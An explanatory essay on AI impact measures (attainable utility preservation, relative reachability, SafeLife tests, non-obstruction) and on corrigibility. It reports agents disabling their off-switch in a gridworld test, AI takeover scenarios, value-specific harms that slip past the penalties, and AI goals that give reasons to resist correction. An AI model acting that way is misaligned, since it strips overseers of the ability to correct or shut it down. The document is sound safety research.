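These scores are for the best of eight penalty weights (β), from 0.1 to 300. The researchers chose the weight separately for each penalty and world, using a performance measure that reflected the designer's true preferences. The results therefore show how well such a penalty can work when someone who knows those preferences sets its weight.

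### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be any reward functions the designer likes. For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the return the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) then uses the formulas

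PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

R is the reward for the task and λ is the weight of the penalty. If each auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, the result is close to relative reachability.

Suppose a robot at the junction in Ana's town gets a reward of 1 for clearing some rubble. It can push the rubble onto the lake road, which takes one hour and permanently blocks the road, or move it to the verge, which takes two hours. With a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, the first plan is worth 1 and the second is worth 0.9, so a robot with no impact penalty blocks the road.

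We now add three auxiliary goals, which give a reward of 1 for each hour at the lake, the library and the junction respectively. If the robot does nothing for an hour and then pursues one of these goals, its expected return is 9 for the lake, 9 for the library and 10 for the junction, so SCALE is 28. If it blocks the lake road, the return for the lake falls to 0 and the others don't change, so PENALTY is 9. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used, the robot loses 0.67 × 9/28, or 0.22, so blocking the road is worth 0.78. Moving the rubble to the verge changes none of the returns, so it is still worth 0.9, and the robot does that instead.

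Dividing by SCALE keeps the penalty the same if someone doubles all the auxiliary rewards, but the penalty still depends on where the zero is set. Adding 2 to every auxiliary reward leaves the best plan for each goal the same but raises SCALE from 28 to 88. The robot would then lose only 0.07 for blocking the road, and would block it. Turner and colleagues also suggest dividing instead by the penalty for some mild action, which avoids this problem because an added constant cancels out.

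### Shared losses and private ones

Whether AUP protects the lake road depends on how many of the auxiliary goals involve the lake. Suppose the junction has roads to a hundred places, with one auxiliary goal for each. SCALE is now 900, but blocking the lake road still changes only one return by 9. The robot loses 0.67 × 9/900, or less than 0.01, so it blocks the road. If it could instead blast the rubble away in one hour, but this would block 99 roads, blasting would lose it 0.66, so it would choose the verge.

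The penalty deters the robot from blocking every road, which is the objective catastrophe, but not from blocking only the lake road, which is the value-specific one. But if the people in town only want to swim, blocking the lake road is as bad for them as blocking every road. AUP protects the lake road only if being careful reduces the robot's reward by less than 0.7 per cent.

Raising λ would not help much. It would have to exceed 10 before the robot spared the lake road. At that level, the penalty for driving to the library would be about as large as the reward for the whole job, because driving there would delay every auxiliary goal except one. A more patient robot, meaning one with a higher discount factor, would receive a smaller penalty for driving. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, a discount factor of about 0.996 worked best.

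In the same example, a few random goals can be enough to detect an objective catastrophe. If the designer draws five of the hundred goals at random, the blast ruins at least four of them. But there is a 95 per cent chance that none of the five involves the lake, in which case blocking the lake road adds no penalty.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small worlds, using 30 random auxiliary goals by default. Each world offered one opportunity for bad behaviour:

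- In Options, the agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner.
- In Damage, it could bump into a pacing human.
- In Correction, it could disable its off-switch.
- In Offset, it could rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back.
- In Interference, it could stop a pallet on its way to a human.

The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task. The researchers subtracted 2 from its score for the bad behaviour, but the agent could not observe this penalty. The full version of AUP simulated nine steps ahead, and several variants each changed one feature of it.

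| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without simulation | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
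| AUP, penalising only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

AUP's advantage over relative reachability in these tests probably had little to do with its random goals. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also penalised gains.

The Correction test shows why an agent may need to look ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.996. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does so immediately, its expected return is 250. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, for a return of 249. The penalty is the difference between the two, which is only 1, even though the agent has avoided a shutdown that would have eliminated nearly all of its return.

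Turner and colleagues found that about five random auxiliary goals were enough in these worlds. They argue that if attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

This is good evidence that some harms are shared across goals, but the tests contained only harms of that sort. They included nothing that was precious to someone but barely affected what else the agent could do. Bumping into the human made the human disappear from the grid, which made many states unreachable. A pot plant that moved and disappeared in the same way would have produced the same penalty.

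The tests also confirmed that too large a penalty leads to inaction. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing for any auxiliary goal. PENALTY then equaled SCALE, so the reward for finishing was 1 − λ, and when λ was above 1 the agent never finished.

### SafeLife

The gridworlds had only dozens of states. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced a more demanding set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, and small disturbances can spread unpredictably. The first agents Wainwright and Eckersley trained did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

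*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. In three of them, the agent earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked areas, and in the fourth for removing red cells. Green cells did not affect the reward. The paper measured side effects by comparing the final arrangement of green cells with what it would have been without the agent.

AUP used a single auxiliary goal in these experiments. The researchers recorded 100,000 frames of an agent acting at random and trained a neural network to compress each frame into one number. That number served as the auxiliary reward, so nobody had to specify that green cells mattered. For comparison, they trained agents without a penalty using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

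| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells, yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value did at least as well as AUP on side effects in the static tasks but earned less reward. When yellow cells kept appearing, this penalty usually made the agent wander and earn no reward. AUP allowed the agent to make changes that were easy to reverse, such as moving a crate and putting it back.

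The main tests used levels the agents had trained on, though AUP also caused fewer side effects than PPO when every episode had a new level. As in the gridworlds, too high a λ made the agent stop moving altogether. The researchers were surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one. They suspected that one goal was enough because destroying patterns lowers attainable utility for most goals.

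AUP cut side effects by 61 per cent in the third task. This is a large improvement for someone who values green cells in general, but someone who cares about one particular green pattern gets only better odds that it will survive.

### A bucket of water

Armstrong's thought experiment concerns a value-specific loss. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and a bucket of water stands at the edge. The quickest way is to run through the pool and kick the bucket into it. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's.

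If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can reverse this action by refilling the bucket. If an industrial process requires the water's exact balance of salts, reversing it takes a lot of work. And if the water comes from the last bath someone's late husband took, the action is irreversible. The robot, the bucket and the pool are physically the same in all three cases.

Turner replied in the comments that kicking the bucket would affect attainable utility for most goals, so the agent would walk round it. Armstrong answered that kicking the bucket is sometimes necessary.

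Another commenter, Michael Cohen, suggested that AUP could partly distinguish the cases without any information about human preferences. If the water is useful for many goals, losing it delays each goal by roughly the time needed to replace it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a one-step refill reduces the value of those goals by 1 per cent, while an industrial salt mixture that takes a hundred steps to prepare reduces it by 63 per cent. The agent would therefore be more careful with the salt mixture.

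This works because losing the mixture makes many goals harder to achieve. The bath water, by contrast, is useful for almost nothing, so spilling it affects hardly any auxiliary goal, and the penalty is about the same as for ordinary water.

Krakovna, who also commented on the post, summarised the objection as saying that an impact measure with no information about values can't distinguish a valuable bucket from a worthless one. She proposed two ways to include this information. The weight of the penalty can reflect how much the task matters compared with the bucket, so that the robot will kick the bucket over to reach a fire on the other side of the pool. Weights on the individual goals can reflect how much the water matters.

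As Krakovna noted, an agent can infer some preferences from the state in which it finds the world, so these weights needn't come from asking people. A room full of intact vases suggests that people have taken care not to break them. A bucket of old bath water that somebody has kept for years is also evidence of a preference, but a robot could easily mistake it for one that somebody forgot to empty.

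In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that an impact measure that is both useful and independent of human values is probably impossible, and credited the point to Rohin Shah. The host, Daniel Filan, had compared a butterfly whose wingbeat changes the world's weather a year later with an agent that deliberately sends a hurricane to a major city. Both greatly change the state of the world, but people would want to penalize only the second.

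Krakovna was less sure whether adding human preferences makes an impact measure as hard to build as a full model of human values. She thought a separate term for low impact might still be worthwhile because it would make the reward function easier to interpret. Armstrong thinks impact measures need only some human preferences, since people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small impact.

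Turner had a different reason for keeping values out of impact measures. Designers want an impact measure in case an AI system learns the wrong values, and a measure that relies heavily on learned values could then fail too. He mainly wanted the measure to stop an agent from taking power from people, so that they could still correct it. Spilling the bath water would be a painful loss, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from switching the robot off.

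### Taking power without an objective catastrophe

Charlie Steiner warned that an agent could avoid objective catastrophes and still dethrone humans. Turner wasn't proposing such an agent, and AUP instead penalises changes in what the agent itself can achieve. In the earlier example of humans and an AI at a junction with a hundred roads, a takeover raises the AI's average attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.99. The AI's attainable utility doesn't fall for any goal, so a measure that penalises only losses gives a penalty of 0. AUP also penalises gains, so its PENALTY is about 98 per cent of SCALE.

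With λ at 0.67, the AI then loses 0.66 for taking over. This penalty will deter the AI if a takeover would earn it an extra 0.5, but not if it would earn an extra 5. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making desirable changes. For example, a robot could incur a penalty for building a second road to the lake.

AUP can also overlook catastrophes that affect only humans. After the trauma in Turner's example, humans can achieve almost none of their goals, but the AI may be able to make red cubes as well as before. Its attainable utilities hardly change, so the penalty is small, unless the AI depended on human help or humans had been in its way. Adding more random goals doesn't solve this problem, because the formula still measures the AI's abilities rather than those of humans.

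### Choosing goals that people might have

One remedy is to choose auxiliary goals that people plausibly have. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then giving it a more ambitious task with the earlier tasks as auxiliary goals. The penalty would then cover breaking vases, making a mess or damaging the equipment, without anyone having to list those harms.

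In Ana's town, a designer could draw the auxiliary goals from the residents' own goals. If a third of them want to swim, the robot's penalty for blocking the lake road is 0.67 × 1/3, or 0.22, so it moves the rubble to the verge even though there are a hundred roads. The designer needs to know roughly what people want and how many want it, but not how each person would trade one thing off against another. This method still gives unusual goals little protection. If only one resident in 10,000 wants to visit the gravel pit, the penalty for blocking that road is less than 0.0001.

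The auxiliary goals could also belong to other agents, such as animals. Someone would then have to decide which agents count and how much. The penalty would still measure the AI's ability to pursue those goals, not the agents' own ability. To protect the abilities of people or animals, the designer would need a model of what they can do.

Recent research has moved further away from random goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which William Overman and Mohsen Bayati published in May 2026, replaces the auxiliary returns with scores from a group of overseers. These can be smaller AI models, simple safety checks or anything else that gives each action a number. If U is the main agent's own score for an action, qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default action, the system chooses the action with the highest value of

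U(s, a) − λ · Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

After each action, a person or program records a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the weight λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where α is the acceptable average loss and η is a step size. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and a safe action lowers it by 0.005. λ then stays level on average if one action in twenty is a violation.

Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss will not exceed α if a sufficiently cautious system avoids harm. In a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent with deliberately harmful aims. In MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations without lowering reward. Violation rates were close to the targets in both experiments.

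This provides a principled way to choose λ, which AUP lacked. But it again requires considerable knowledge about values, because something has to recognise a violation after it happens. An average is also a poor guarantee against catastrophes. A system that makes one harmless mistake in every twenty actions has the same error rate as one that causes a disaster in every twenty, unless the recorded losses distinguish them. People may not survive the first disaster to record its loss.

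### Non-obstruction

In November 2020, Turner proposed a condition that concerns people's abilities instead of the agent's. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals if, for every goal P in the set,

V_P(AI on) ≥ V_P(AI off).

Here V_P is the value people would achieve if P were their goal and they pursued it as they actually would. The AI doesn't have to help with any of these goals, but switching it on must not lower V_P for any of them.

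Turner's example is a small game with three possible endings: pancakes, doughnuts and dogs. If people leave the AI off, they can choose doughnuts or dogs. If they switch it on, it chooses among all three. There are six ways to rank the endings. An AI that always chooses pancakes is non-obstructive only for the two rankings that put pancakes first. One that always chooses doughnuts is non-obstructive for the three rankings that put doughnuts above dogs. An AI that lets people choose is non-obstructive for all six.

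Unlike an average, this condition protects a rare goal as fully as a common one. If the set includes visiting the gravel pit, an AI that blocks the only road there is obstructive, even if just one resident wants to go. The designer doesn't need to know which of the goals people have or how much each matters.

The designer has to decide which goals belong in the set. The set can't include every goal, because switching on any AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches one on. Most people would also want to leave out the goal of torturing others, since otherwise an AI that prevented torture would count as obstructing a goal in the set. These choices require some knowledge of human values, though much less than writing a complete utility function would.

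The condition also requires predicting what people would do for each goal. This is an advantage in principle, because it covers manipulation. If Ana would end up with blue shoes after asking an AI for advice, no matter which shoes she had wanted, the AI has obstructed most of her possible preferences. But nobody knows how to calculate such a prediction for real people, and one reader objected that the definition leaves most of the difficulty in that prediction. Turner presented non-obstruction as a way to analyse AI systems, not as a method for building them.

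The comparison with leaving the AI off also causes problems. If people are doomed without the AI, an AI that kills them does not count as obstructive. And a helpful AI counts as obstructive if switching it on sets off a nuclear bomb through a long chain of accidents.

AUP can be seen as an indirect attempt at non-obstruction. A comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* describes AUP's aim as an agent that doesn't obstruct people in practice, even though it isn't explicitly trying to avoid obstructing them. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) later analysed non-obstruction formally alongside "shutdown instructability", a form of corrigibility. Corrigibility requires an agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without influencing the overseer inappropriately. Carey and Everitt prove that shutdown instructability preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to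 the user.

Corrigibility is a practical way to pursue non-obstruction, because people who can correct an AI can usually redirect it towards whatever they want. But corrigibility doesn't guarantee non-obstruction. An AI that hurts one random person every day could still let people switch it off, and an AI that acts very quickly could do great damage before anyone tried to stop it.

It also has to compete with the AI's other goals, most of which give it a reason to resist being changed. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to turn an ordinary goal into one that gives the AI no such reason. The method rewards an action for how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected all updates, rather than for what it actually achieves, so accepting an update doesn't reduce the AI's reward. The paper reports that systems with such goals accepted shutdown and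 goal changes, both in navigation puzzles and when language models wrote code, and still performed well when no update came.

Designers who use this method don't have to list the goals people might have, but they must specify what counts as a proper update and who may make one. If the only person with that authority never swims, the robot may still block the lake road, and Ana will have to persuade that person to correct it.
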